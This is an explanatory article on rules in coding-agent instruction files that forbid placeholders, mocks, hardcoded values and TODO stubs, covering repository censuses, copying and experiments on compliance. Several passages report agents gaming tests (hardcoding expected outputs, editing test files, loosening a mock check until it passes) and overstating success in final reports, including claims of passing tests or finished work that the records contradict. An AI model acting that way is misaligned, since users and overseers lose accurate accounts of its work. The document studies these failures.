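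The sceptics in *AI Agent Rules* write their own rules instead. One member had looked for a general set of Django rules in May 2025 and found nothing great, only a lot of text along the lines of "be a super duper smart senior developer". He doubted that such text helped, and pointed out that every Django project has its own setup. His most useful practice was to wait for the agent to do something he didn't want, write a rule about it, then have the agent read the rule and redo the work. A second member had arrived at the same method independently and said the rules were underwhelming at first but now saved a lot of time.

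Redoing the work gives some immediate feedback and starts from a mistake that somebody saw. It isn't a controlled test, since the agent might have done better on a second attempt without the rule. Mnimiy's experience also favors starting from observed mistakes. Mnimiy cut rules gathered from social media because they mostly repeated Chang's four in other words or suited only certain projects. Telling Claude to be "senior" didn't work.

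This criticism applies less to an anti-placeholder rule than to praise for the model's intelligence. The rule names a fault that occurs in any language or framework, and a reviewer can look for it in the code. The criticism still applies to copied details, such as which folder holds the tests, whether integration tests may use mocks, and what the agent should do when it lacks a password. A team that copies the rule has to supply these details itself.

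## How common are these rules, and how much copying do repository studies find?

Researchers have counted instruction files in tens of thousands of repositories and sorted their contents by subject. The main studies do not count rules against placeholders separately, so any estimate has to come from broader categories, such as prohibitions and rules about tests. The studies have more data on copying, but their results range from 1% of projects to 38% of developers, depending on what they measure.

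### How many projects have an instruction file

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports a census of 22,854 public GitHub repositories taken on 16 October 2026. Each had at least 1,000 stars, a change within the previous 90 days and one of thirteen main programming languages. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top folder. Counting other formats, such as Copilot's and Cursor's files, raises the share to 29.1%.

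The most popular projects are much more likely to have one of the two files. The share is 23.2% among repositories with 1,000 to 5,000 stars and 59.6% among the 89 with at least 100,000. It also varies by language, from 13.0% of C projects to 40.8% of TypeScript projects. Projects about language models, generative AI or agents make up 27.9% of the repositories with these files and 13.3% of similar repositories without them.

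*GHAgentFiles* (Cardoen, Mens and Decan, 2026) found a lower share in a larger collection. It identified files for six coding agents in more than 27,000 of over 165,000 repositories, or about 16%. It also counted skills and subagent definitions, so the two shares aren't directly comparable.

Many projects have the same instructions under two names, which can make one team's rule look like two copies. In the census, 2,388 repositories have both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. In 1,540 of these, CLAUDE.md links to, imports or points to AGENTS.md, sometimes with a few additions. Another 598 have two files with separate content. Zarzycki therefore treats all the text in a repository's two files as one instruction set.

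*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026), a study of 3,387 files, compares the topics in the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md of the same repository. It divides the number of topics the two files share by the number that appear in either, so a score of 1 means identical topics. The median is 0.929. This similarity is within single projects, so it isn't evidence that rules spread from one project to another.

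### What the census found in the files

Zarzycki used Claude Haiku 5.5 to split the files into 341,852 statements, each containing one claim or instruction, and to sort them by subject and form. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, coded a sample of 1,198 files. The main percentages come from the 992 repositories whose text Sonnet coded completely, weighted to represent all repositories with instruction files.

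The median instruction set is 818 words long, and 98.2% of the sets contain at least one rule. Prohibitions appear in 77.8% of the sets but make up only 15.8% of the directives in an average repository. (A directive is any statement that requires, forbids, recommends or permits something.)

Only 26.3% of the repositories have one of these files, so about a fifth of popular, active projects have a root instruction file that prohibits anything. This means no more than a fifth or so can ban placeholders in that file. But a team can also state the rule as a requirement, like aider's "COMPLETELY IMPLEMENT the needed code", or put it in a file that the census doesn't cover.

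The most common specific subject of a rule is verifying work before declaring it done, which appears in 49.7% of instruction sets. Such a rule has a similar purpose to an anti-placeholder rule but wouldn't always catch the same fault. For example, the agent that wrote the converter with the fixed exchange rate could have run the test, seen it pass and declared the work done.

Most directives (74.0%) come without a reason, although 82.9% of instruction sets give one somewhere. Only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence. A developer who copies a typical rule therefore doesn't learn what mistake prompted it. The missing reasons also make it hard to study where rules came from, because a rule that a team wrote after a bad release can look exactly like one copied from elsewhere.

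### The closest figures to an anti-placeholder rule

Zarzycki gives more detail for four subjects, one of which is writing tests. Haiku identified 2,586 files with rules on this subject and recorded what the rules require or prohibit. Three of its categories are close to the concerns of an anti-placeholder rule:

| What the rule concerns | Files that require something | Files that prohibit something |
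|---|---|---|
| Mocks and other stand-ins in tests | 12.5% | 5.4% |
| Whether a test is worth having, including bans on trivial tests | 3.6% | 8.1% |
| Protecting tests from being skipped, weakened or deleted | 3.1% | 4.9% |

The 5.4% in the first row is about 140 files, and the 4.9% in the last row is about 127. Each is roughly 2% of the 6,578 files that Zarzycki had coded. Neither kind of ban seems to be standard in popular projects, at least as a rule about tests.

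The 12.5% covers any requirement about mocking, including both "mock all network calls" and "use the real database in integration tests", so it isn't the share of files that require mocks. The split between requiring and prohibiting also depends partly on wording. "Keep every existing test" and "never delete a failing test" protect the same tests, but the first is a requirement and the second a prohibition. If both columns of the last row measure protection, between 4.9% and 8.0% of these files have rules that protect tests, depending on how many files appear in both columns.

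None of these categories covers a fake service in the finished product. A rule against one could appear under code quality or the agent's conduct, but the published tables don't separate it from other rules there. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) investigates how often agents actually use mocks, starting from 2,168 repositories with agent files.

Among 1,345 files with rules on pull-request descriptions, 5.4% require the agent or contributor to mention things like risks, limitations, unverified items and follow-up work. A team with such a rule might have learned about the fixed exchange rate before accepting the change, even if the rule didn't keep it out of the code.

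These detailed percentages come from Haiku's uncorrected codes. Zarzycki checked the models by coding 60 statements before seeing their answers. Excluding plain references, Zarzycki's codes matched the models' in 82–83% of cases on whether a statement was a description or a rule. But they matched in only 43–50% of cases on the broad subject area and 32–37% on the exact subject. The models' codes matched one another much more often, but that consistency doesn't guarantee that a person would sort the rules the same way.

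Zarzycki's published tables have no category for placeholders, stubs or hardcoded outputs. The paper does count some other prohibitions. For example, 7.5% of the repositories with rules on commit messages forbid crediting an AI tool in them. A similar count for placeholders should be possible, because Zarzycki released the annotations and a pointer to the exact version of every file. Someone would still have to read the search results, since "placeholder" is also the name for the grey hint text in an empty form field.

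Other studies sort rules just as broadly. *Agent READMEs* (2025) covers 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. Its categories include testing and implementation details but nothing as specific as unfinished code. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, divided 7,310 rules from 83 projects into 25 categories. An anti-placeholder rule could fit at least three of them:

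- "AI Behavior & Decision Strategies", with 414 rules, or 5.7% of the total
- "Code Quality Standards", with 254 rules, or 3.5%
- "Testing Strategy", with 640 rules, or 8.8%

All three categories also contain many unrelated rules. The testing category, for instance, includes ordinary advice to write unit and integration tests. Their combined total is therefore a poor measure of how many rules concern placeholders.

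### Copied paragraphs and files

Zarzycki searched 5,998 instruction sets for paragraphs of at least 80 characters that appear word for word in the files of at least three owners. Such paragraphs appear in 205 sets (3.4%). Zarzycki also compared whole files and found that 60 sets (1.0%) are near-duplicates of another owner's file.

Some of the shared text comes from software. About half of the 205 sets also contain text from a command like `/init` or a block that a tool inserted. The Next.js development server, for example, adds a warning that the framework may differ from what the model learned in training. The other 104 sets, or 1.7% of the total, share text but contain neither kind of software-generated text.

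Of the sets with shared text, 32 contain the same behavioural guidelines for coding agents. Zarzycki doesn't name the guidelines, but the description would fit the file that Forrest Chang based on Andrej Karpathy's complaints. If that is the source, only about 0.5% of the instruction sets contain recognisable paragraphs from the file, though its repository has more than 200,000 stars. Some developers may have reworded the guidelines or put them in a personal file.

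These tests could easily miss a copied anti-placeholder rule because the rule is short. Aider's sentence "You NEVER leave comments describing code without implementing it!" has 65 characters, and the template line "leave NO todo's, placeholders or missing pieces" has 47. Either would be too short to count as its own paragraph. Inside a longer paragraph, it would count only if the surrounding text also matched.

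Small edits have the same effect. If a developer copies a paragraph but changes "todo's" to "to-do items", the paragraph no longer matches. Such edits can accumulate over time in popular projects, since 81.8% of the instruction sets changed after their creation. To be detected, a copy must also match paragraphs from two other owners in the census. If one popular project took a rule from a little-known repository and nobody else in the census had the same paragraph, Zarzycki's test would not detect it.

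Repository studies cannot count personal rules kept in `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` or Cursor's settings. The forum member who used aider's sentence "in basically everything" may have left no public trace of it except his post. Zarzycki's copying tests also leave out instruction files in subfolders and separate rule files in `.claude/rules/` or `.cursor/rules`.

The 3.4% is therefore best understood as a low estimate of the share of popular projects that have reused text in their main instruction files. It doesn't show which project copied from which, because three projects can share a paragraph that they all took from a fourth.

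The census also found that 15.8% of instruction sets have a signature associated with an `/init` command, most often the standard opening line of Claude Code's version. Altogether, 33.1% have some trace of a generator, a tool or another project, or were created in a commit marked as an AI's work. Zarzycki warns that these traces don't establish who wrote which text. A model drafting a new file might also add "no placeholders" because it learned the phrase from thousands of older files, in which case researchers couldn't trace the rule to a single source.

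### Duplicated lines in Cursor rules

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2026) compared individual lines and found far more duplication. They studied 1,876 Cursor `.mdc` rule files from 401 repositories, most of them belonging to organisations. Across the repositories, 19,917 lines, or 28.7%, were exact duplicates.

A line is much easier to match than a paragraph. Jiang and Nam quote the repeated line "Prefer iteration and modularization over code duplication", which at 57 characters would be too short for Zarzycki's test on its own. Simpler lines, such as "Use TypeScript", could match by chance because many people might write them independently. Zarzycki also required the matching files to belong to different owners, a condition that Jiang and Nam don't describe.

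A few repositories account for much of the duplicated text, so the typical project in this sample contained much less copying than the overall figure suggests. Among repositories that were not complete duplicates of another, the average share of duplicated lines was 16.3%, but in the top ten it exceeded 96%.

The category most relevant to anti-placeholder rules is what Jiang and Nam call LLM directives, which are instructions about how the model should work, as opposed to facts about the project or general programming advice. Half of the repositories have at least one, although they make up only 8% of the lines. The largest group, found in 36% of repositories, covers the model's behaviour and includes requests to ask questions, check assumptions or avoid specific mistakes.

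Duplicated lines are more common among these directives than among information about the project. Jiang and Nam suggest that such instructions are easier to generalise, or that developers reuse them because this kind of writing is new. Both explanations would apply to a ban on placeholders, which makes sense in almost any project. The higher duplication is probably the best statistical evidence that developers copy such bans more than they copy most other text in these files, but it is only a hint. The category also includes personas such as "You are an expert in Python" and step-by-step workflows, which may account for much of the duplication.

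Jiang and Nam also traced some lines by hand. A project called papermark had copied "You MUST use @trigger.dev/sdk/v3" from Trigger.dev, which makes that software. Other projects had taken lines from PatrickJS's awesome-cursorrules collection, which confirms that some repositories use its texts. A few files contained a model's conversational remarks, such as "Okay, I can help you summarize this pattern", which someone had probably pasted in without editing.

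### What developers report

Cai and colleagues asked developers directly how they create their rules. They sent invitations to people who had changed rule files on GitHub and received 99 usable answers. Respondents could choose more than one method:

| Method | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Generate rules with AI, then refine them | 71.7% |
| Add a rule only when the AI makes a mistake | 48.5% |
| Copy rules from other projects or templates, then modify them | 38.4% |
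| Write rules from scratch | 35.4% |

The 38.4% who copy can be much higher than the 3.4% in the census because the survey counts people who ever use the method, while the census counts instruction sets in popular projects that still contain a matching paragraph. The survey option also specifies that developers modify what they copy, which prevents a word-for-word match.

Cai and colleagues delivered 2,140 survey invitations, and fewer than 5% led to a usable answer. People with an interest in rules may have been more likely to reply. About 43% of respondents were in China. Cai and colleagues also didn't ask which rules people copied, so the results don't show whether they copied bans on placeholders.

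Among survey respondents, 77.8% chose correcting the AI's errors as a reason for changing existing rule files. This fits the many stories of developers who added a ban after an agent left code unfinished. But in the projects' histories, Cai and colleagues found 504 rule changes with a clear reason and classified only 32 of them (6.3%) as corrections. Most of the rest extended the rules to new parts of the project, gave the model more background or updated the rules to match the code.

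Cai and colleagues think that the frustration of fixing an AI's mistake makes corrections more memorable than routine updates. Poor records could also explain part of the gap. The researchers started with 1,540 rule changes and excluded about two thirds because the reason wasn't clear enough. A developer who adds "never leave stubs" in anger may well describe the change as "update rules", which would leave it out of the count. The survey and the histories also measure different things, since someone who makes one correction and ten routine updates can still choose correction as a reason in the survey.

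In 22 of the 32 corrections, developers added a new rule instead of editing or deleting an old one. A file that grows this way could end up with several bans on the same fault, perhaps one copied and another written after the first failed.

### Small projects and files that never change

The census covers only popular projects, but many people who paste rules work on small ones. The 12,110 `.cursorrules` files that Sun and colleagues collected came from 11,427 repositories. Of these repositories, 68.5% had a single contributor, and the median had 29 commits. Zarzycki found a `.cursorrules` file in the top folder of only 94 repositories, so the two populations barely overlap.

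In these smaller projects, 67.3% of the files never changed after they were created, whereas about four in five instruction sets in the census had changed. The projects differ in size and activity, and the formats differ too, so the contrast doesn't show that Cursor users are less careful. Many of the small projects may have ended before anyone needed to revise the rules.

Developers also tended to add the files early. Among the files for which Sun and colleagues report the timing, developers added 40.7% within a day of creating the repository. Of the files added within the first three hours, 63.4% were added in the first 20 minutes. Developers usually added the files along with other work. Of the commits that added a `.cursorrules` file, 60.7% affected more than ten files and 14.9% added only that file.

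Sun and colleagues did not measure copying. A developer who adds a finished rule file within minutes and never changes it might well have pasted it from a collection, but they could also have started from a project template, generated the file with a model or reused a personal set of rules. They might also have worked on the project privately for weeks before uploading everything to a new repository, so rules that appeared on GitHub on the first day could still come from long experience.

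Copies might be easier to find in these small projects than in the ones in the census. If a developer pasted "leave NO todo's, placeholders or missing pieces" in late 2024 and never edited the file again, an exact-text search should find the line. In a busy project, developers might have reworded the same line several times.

Such a search would also help date the line, because Sun and colleagues recorded when developers created and changed each file. The earliest match might not be the original, because the text could have come from a forum, a private file or a repository that no longer exists. But it would show that the wording existed by a certain date, which the undated forum posts often can't do.

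### How far the counts support "widely copied"

The counts support the claim that developers copy instruction text. Copying is less common in popular projects' main files than the fame of the collections might suggest, and more common in the Cursor projects that Jiang and Nam studied. More than a third of the developers in Cai and colleagues' survey report copying and adapting rules.

The claim that the anti-placeholder rule is "widely copied" still rests on examples. The strongest is a forum post containing aider's three sentences, but it doesn't show how many other people copied them.

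A keyword search of the files behind the census would show how common the rule is, but only partly how much of it is copied. If hundreds of projects forbade "placeholders", some of their developers would have copied the rule, some would have accepted a model's suggestion, and others would have written it themselves after wasting time on a function that did nothing. A long, unusual sentence that appeared in several files could distinguish the copies, but "no placeholders" is too short and ordinary a phrase to do so.

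## What do the rules forbid, and what legitimate work do they catch?

Developers often shorten the anti-placeholder rule to something like "no mocks, no hardcoding, no TODO stubs". Taken literally, each ban also forbids ordinary good practice. Developers in the survey by Cai and colleagues typically corrected an AI's errors by adding a new prohibition. A rule written that way can easily omit exceptions for cases where the banned technique is appropriate.

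### Mocks

A ban on mocks targets fake components in the finished product, such as a payment service that never charges the card. It also targets tests that replace the thing they should be checking, so that they pass whether or not the product works.

Programmers call any stand-in used in a test a test double. The testing literature distinguishes five kinds, shown here for the currency converter:

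| Test double | What it would do in a test of the converter |
|---|---|
| Dummy | Fill a required slot, such as a logger that the test never uses |
| Stub | Give a preset answer, such as a rate of 0.90 |
| Spy | Record the calls that the converter makes, for the test to check |
| Mock | Check that the converter makes the expected calls |
| Fake | Work in a simplified way, such as a service that looks up rates in a short list |

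In everyday use, "mock" covers all five. "Stub" is ambiguous too. In testing it means a stand-in with preset answers, but in most anti-placeholder rules it means an unfinished function. An agent told "no stubs" could reasonably apply the ban to either.

Stand-ins keep unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time, fast and repeatable. They can also create situations that are hard to produce with the real service, such as a timeout on demand. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment function that may contact the bank up to three times, retrying only after a timeout. In the paper's test, a mock bank times out on the first call and approves the second. A faulty version of the function contacts the bank a third time despite the approval. Both this version and the correct one report success, so a test that checked only the result would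 miss the fault. The mock catches it by counting the calls.

Ning and colleagues also cite earlier research in which 83% of tests with mocks used them because the real component was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. A team that banned mocks outright would have to drop many of these tests or make them slow and erratic.

Projects disagree about when tests should use mocks. The CLAUDE.md of browser-use, a tool that lets AI models operate a web browser, contains "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!" but makes an exception for the language model. The Copilot file of Home Assistant, a home automation system, has nearly the opposite instruction, "Mock external APIs". Home Assistant connects to many companies' devices and services, and its developers couldn't keep them all on hand for testing. Each rule may suit its own project, but either could do harm if copied into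 the other.

A narrower wording would be "Keep mocks in test code. In unit tests, mock only dependencies that need a network, cost money or return results that vary between runs."

### How often agents add mocks

In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes examined 1,254,878 commits made in 2025 across 2,168 repositories. All had files or folders for Claude, Copilot or Cursor, and their main language was Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They labelled a commit as an agent's if its author or co-author field named a coding agent, which gave 48,563 agent commits. They then searched the test files changed in each commit for new names containing "mock", "stub", "fake", "spy" or "dummy", and for a few standard mocking commands.

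| Measure | Agents | Other committers |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that add or change tests | 23% | 13% |
| Test commits that add mocks | 36% | 26% |
| Same, median repository with 10–49 agent commits | 27% | 24% |
| Same, median repository with 50 or more agent commits | 36% | 28% |

The second row is the main result. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they compare agents with other committers in the same project, who work with the same code and conventions. Hora and Robbes measured the size of these differences with Cliff's delta, which is 0 when neither group tends to score higher and 1 when every value in one group exceeds every value in the other. It was a negligible 0.002 for the less active repositories and a small 0.252 for the more active ones. So part of the overall gap probably comes from agents doing more of their work in projects that already use many mocks.

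The study can't show whether agents add too many mocks. Hora and Robbes count a commit that adds one sensible mock the same as a commit that adds twenty needless ones, and they leave the quality of the mocks to future work. The comparison group may also include code that agents wrote and people committed under their own names. Hora and Robbes looked for mocks only in test files, so the study doesn't measure how often agents put fake services in the product.

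Agents also seemed to use fewer kinds of test double. They added fakes in 32% of the repositories where they added mocks, compared with 57% for other committers. But other committers made about ten times as many mock commits across the dataset, which gave them more chances to use each kind at least once.

Hora and Robbes recommend that developers put guidance on mocking in their instruction files. About 13,000 of the 112,000 CLAUDE.md files on GitHub in October 2025 mentioned mocks. In browser-use, Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits with mocks. Three concerned the language model, which the project's rule allows, and the other two seemed to fall outside that exemption.

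### Whether generated mocks are any good

To test quality directly, Ning and colleagues took 165 sets of tests for real Java and Python projects, removed the mocks, their preset answers and the checks on how the code called them, and asked models to fill in the missing parts. They compared six models working alone with three coding agents, including Claude Code. All three ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro, so the results don't show how Claude Code performs with Anthropic's models.

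Agents were much better at producing tests that passed. In Java, 44.1% of DeepSeek's tests passed when it worked alone, and 71.2% to 88.7% passed when it worked inside an agent. But the agents' tests weren't consistently closer to the originals. For the preset answers in the Python tests, DeepSeek alone had an F1 score of 64.5%, and the agents averaged 49.5%. F1 combines how much of the original a model reproduced with how much of its output was correct.

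The comparison is somewhat harsh on the agents. They had five minutes per task and no access to the code of the components they were replacing, and some ran out of time. A preset answer can also make a valid test even if it differs from the original.

One example from the open-source project Zipkin doesn't depend on the scoring. The original test required exactly two calls to a function that looks up a database version. Claude Code first wrote a check for one call, which failed. It then changed the check to "at least once", and the test passed. The new check can't detect an unnecessary third call, the fault that the mock caught in the payment example.

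To measure this loss, Ning and colleagues planted faults that the original mock checks could detect. The generated checks caught about 71% of them in Java and 86% in Python. A rule that keeps mocks out of the product would not prevent this problem. A developer who allows mocks in tests should also tell the agent not to loosen a check just to make a test pass.

### Hardcoded values

"No hardcoding" can refer to a faked result, such as the 0.90 in the currency converter, or to a real setting stored in the wrong place, such as the Stripe key in the Cursor article.

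One popular toolkit of agent rules includes the line "No hardcoded values (use constants or config)" in its checklist. The words in brackets show that the rule is about settings. An agent could follow it by moving the converter's fixed rate into a setting called `USD_TO_EUR=0.90`, but customers would still get the wrong amount.

Agents sometimes fake results. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat by hardcoding the test cases or editing the test files. Both Codex and Claude Code engaged in explicit reward hacking, which means earning a passing result without doing the intended work. Because the environment was designed to make cheating easy, this doesn't show how often agents cheat in ordinary projects.

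*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, has a procedure for telling a faked answer from a harmless constant. The auditor lists the numbers and strings that the agent added to the code, finds the ones that also appear in the tests, and judges each match by hand. Common values such as 0, an empty string or a standard error message are usually harmless, but an exact expected output or a value that exists only in the test data is suspicious. In the converter, 0.90 appears in both the function and its test, so the procedure would flag it.

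The same audit looks for code that treats the test's inputs as special cases:

```python
def usd_to_eur(amount):
    if amount == 100:
        return 90
    return 0
```

Changing the input slightly exposes this trick, because the function returns 90 for 100 dollars and nothing for 101. The same change wouldn't expose the fixed rate of 0.90, which gives a plausible answer for any amount, so the test would have to change the rate as well.

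Researchers also use hidden tests, which the agent never sees. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between an agent's pass rate on visible tests and its pass rate on hidden ones that combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check three types of query separately and a hidden test use all three at once. Weaker models had larger gaps. But a program can fail a hidden test because of an honest mistake, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't alone evidence of reward hacking. That study counts a solution as cheating only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them.

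Read literally, a ban on hardcoded values would forbid the number of cents in a euro, a default limit of three retries and the expected answer in every test. A narrower wording would be: "Compute or fetch any result that depends on the input or on live data. Never copy an expected answer from a test into the code." If the maintainers also want settings kept in one place, that belongs in a separate rule.

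### TODO comments and stubs

A ban on "// TODO" comments, like the one in the Cursor article, is meant to stop agents from writing a note in place of the code and treating the job as done. But programmers also use TODO comments to record work they have deliberately put off, and a stub can be a normal stage of development. Someone who writes tests first may start with an empty function, and a user may ask for only the outline of a program. The toolkit with the checklist even tells agents to put a test plan "with TODOs" in their pull requests.

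The main argument against the ban is that a TODO comment marks the place where code is missing. Anyone can find it with a text search, and it remains after the conversation ends. The easiest way to comply with the ban is to delete the comment. If the agent did that in the payment function, the shop would still take no money, and nothing in the file would show that the payment code was missing. The agent might also replace the comment with a fixed value that looks like working code.

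*TODO* (2026), a study of code comments that mention generative AI, gives some idea of what would be lost. It found 81 comments in which developers also admitted a shortcoming in the code. In 17 of them, the developers had put off testing, as in "TODO: test this Copilot generated code". Other people working on the project might have no other record that the code was untested. Developers wrote these comments, though, so the comments don't show how honestly agents label gaps in their own work.

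Supporters of the ban can reply that an agent should either finish the work or say in its closing message what is unfinished. This reply is partly right, since many users read only that message.

Some evidence supports trusting an agent that admits a gap. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks coding agents to build and improve other agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol claimed that its final program produced the required output in two trial cases, although it had never run that version.

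Getting agents to make the admission is difficult. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), overstated success was the largest category, with 235 claims, or 69.3% of the total. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed its work to a different branch from the one in the user's pull request. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to check a feature item by item. The agent replied that all ten tasks were complete, but the developer then hit an error because the database lacked a column.

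Reports also leave things out when the work succeeds. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) examined 30 repairs that had passed hidden tests, using 1,172 questions about the state of the work. The full record of the agent's actions was a better source of answers than the user's instructions and the agent's reports, by 34.8 percentage points. Some of the missing details may not have mattered to the user, but a failed attempt or a workaround often would.

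None of these studies tests whether banning TODO comments hides unfinished work, and no published experiment seems to. A researcher could test this by giving agents tasks that they can't fully complete, banning TODO comments in half of the runs, and counting the gaps that neither the code nor the report discloses. For now, the concern is a plausible inference. Given the studies of agents' reports, though, it is risky to rely on the closing message alone.

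A narrower wording would be: "A TODO comment does not count as finished work. If you cannot finish something, mark the gap in the code and report it."

### Rewriting the three bans

Suppose the online shop's instruction file contains only "no mocks, no hardcoding, no TODO stubs". A fuller version could look like this:

```markdown
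## Simulated and unfinished work
These rules apply to the code when you hand it over. If the user asks for
a prototype or an outline, you may simulate parts, but list the simulated parts.
```

- Outside `tests/`, use real services. Unit tests may replace anything
  that needs a network, costs money or gives changing answers.
- Tests in `tests/integration/` must call the provider's test system.
- Compute or fetch results that depend on the input or on live data.
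  Named constants, default settings and expected values in tests are fine.
- When a test fails, fix the code. Change the test only if it is wrong,
  and explain the change in your final message.
- If you cannot finish a part, make it raise an error, add a TODO that
  says what is missing, and list it under "Not finished" in your final
  message. List anything you could not run under "Not checked".
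- Delete a TODO only when the work is done or no longer needed.
```

Under this rule, the converter's unit test can keep its stand-in rate of 0.90, but the function has to fetch the live rate. Moving the fixed rate to a settings file wouldn't satisfy the rule, because the result depends on live data. If the agent has no internet access, it lists the untested call to the service under "Not checked".

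If nobody has told the agent which payment company to use, it could leave the payment function like this:

```javascript
async function processPayment(amount) {
  // TODO: connect a payment provider (none specified)
  throw new Error('Payments are not connected');
}
```

The original ban forbids this function because it is a stub with a TODO comment. It is still much safer than the earlier version, because the error stops the shop from treating the order as paid. The user can see what the agent needs to know in the entry under "Not finished".

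A team would have to adapt the longer rule. The line about integration tests makes sense only if the shop's provider offers a test system. A sales-tax rate is a borderline case because it may change only once in several years, so a team might reasonably keep it in a settings file and add it to the exceptions.

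## Do agents obey instruction files, and this rule in particular?

A team that adopts the longer rule for its online shop could judge it by whether the agent completes more tasks, follows the file's instructions, or fakes fewer results. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it can run every test command in the file and still write a fixed exchange rate into the converter. It can also obey the rule, report that the converter is unfinished, and fail the task. Most experiments on instruction files measure task success or compliance with ordinary rules, and very few measure faking.

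### Task success, time and cost

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues to resolve, and on 138 new tasks they built. The SWE-bench tasks come from popular Python projects with no instruction files, so the team had each agent generate one first. The new tasks come from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had already written an instruction file. An agent succeeded if its change passed all the tests for the task.

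| Agent and model (138 new tasks) | Success, no file | Success, generated file | Success, developers' file | Cost per task, no file | Cost per task, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | $1.15 | $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | $0.38 | $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | $0.18 | $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | $0.13 | $0.15 |

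On average, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by 2, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both kinds of file raised costs, with generated files raising the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks. Agents given a file ran more tests and searched and read more of the code, often because they were following the file's instructions.

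Many of the files describe how the code is organised, which didn't help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. But when Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the projects, the generated instruction files improved success by 2.7% on average. This suggests the instruction files mostly repeat what an agent can find for itself. The team recommends limiting them to requirements that the project's other documentation doesn't cover, and a rule about placeholders would usually qualify.

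Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, reported reductions in time and output instead. They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without it. With the file, the median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median output fell from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. They didn't measure whether the code was correct. They compared the agent's changes on a sample of 50 tasks with the changes people had made, but only to confirm that the agent had produced a real attempt.

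Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, measured correctness and efficiency, though with far fewer tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python repositories, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 and two more. Each agent tried every task three times under each condition. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its attempts with no instructions and 55.6% with the full AGENTS.md in its system prompt. Codex passed 58.8% without instructions and 56.9% with the full file. With so few tasks, the experiment had about a 40% chance of missing even a 30-point effect, so these results can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

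The three studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, since the two that measured correctness both found no clear effect. They differ on efficiency, even for similar models. Gloaguen and colleagues found that Codex with GPT-5.2 took slightly more steps and cost more with a developer's file, while Lulla and colleagues found that Codex with a close relative of that model finished sooner with one.

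The tasks and measures explain some of this. Lulla and colleagues used changes of no more than 100 lines, and kept only projects whose AGENTS.md described the architecture and conventions. In the 138 tasks, the original changes averaged 119 lines and ranged up to 1,973. Developers also pay for input tokens as well as output tokens, so time and output tokens don't fully measure cost. In the pull-request study, the median number of input tokens was slightly higher with the file.

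The file's instructions probably matter too. One of Khatri's repositories had an AGENTS.md with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. With it, that number fell to 2.44, and the average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. In a repository with fast tests, Claude Code took longer with the file. So an instruction that prevents a slow mistake can save time, while one that requires extra checks will usually add time.

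Khatri suggests that earlier studies may also disagree because they used tasks that were informative for different agents. A task can show whether a file helps only if the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails it, and six of the 15 shared tasks met this condition for just one of the two agents. This difference in tasks can't explain much of the disagreement with Gloaguen and colleagues, though. Khatri describes their agents as Claude models, but they also tested Codex and Qwen Code and found no significant effect overall.

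His examination of near misses, attempts that failed only one to four tests, is more useful for judging an anti-placeholder rule. In one, the agent built an entire compiler optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it retried a request after a login token expired, but the task required it to refresh the token before it expired. Nothing in the AGENTS.md files would have fixed either problem. A ban on stubs doesn't supply the missing skill either, but it might affect what an agent does when it gets stuck.

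Some instruction files make results worse. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports an experiment by a single researcher with four agents and 20 small repositories. The overall pass rate on hidden tests was 98.2% without a rules file and 90.9% with one. Nearly all of the drop came from Codex CLI, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. For the other three agents combined, the pass rates with and without a rules file differed by only 1.3 points.

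Two rules in the file conflicted on these tasks, which the researcher hadn't planned. One required agents to add idempotency keys, identifiers that keep a repeated request from taking effect twice, and the other required them to do exactly what the task asked. The hidden tests are based on the researcher's own reading of the second rule, so another reader might have judged Codex less harshly.

In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex claimed in its closing message that it had finished the job and passed every test, although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. The tests that Codex had added itself did pass. A user who read only the closing message would have had no reason to check the code.

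### Compliance with ordinary rules

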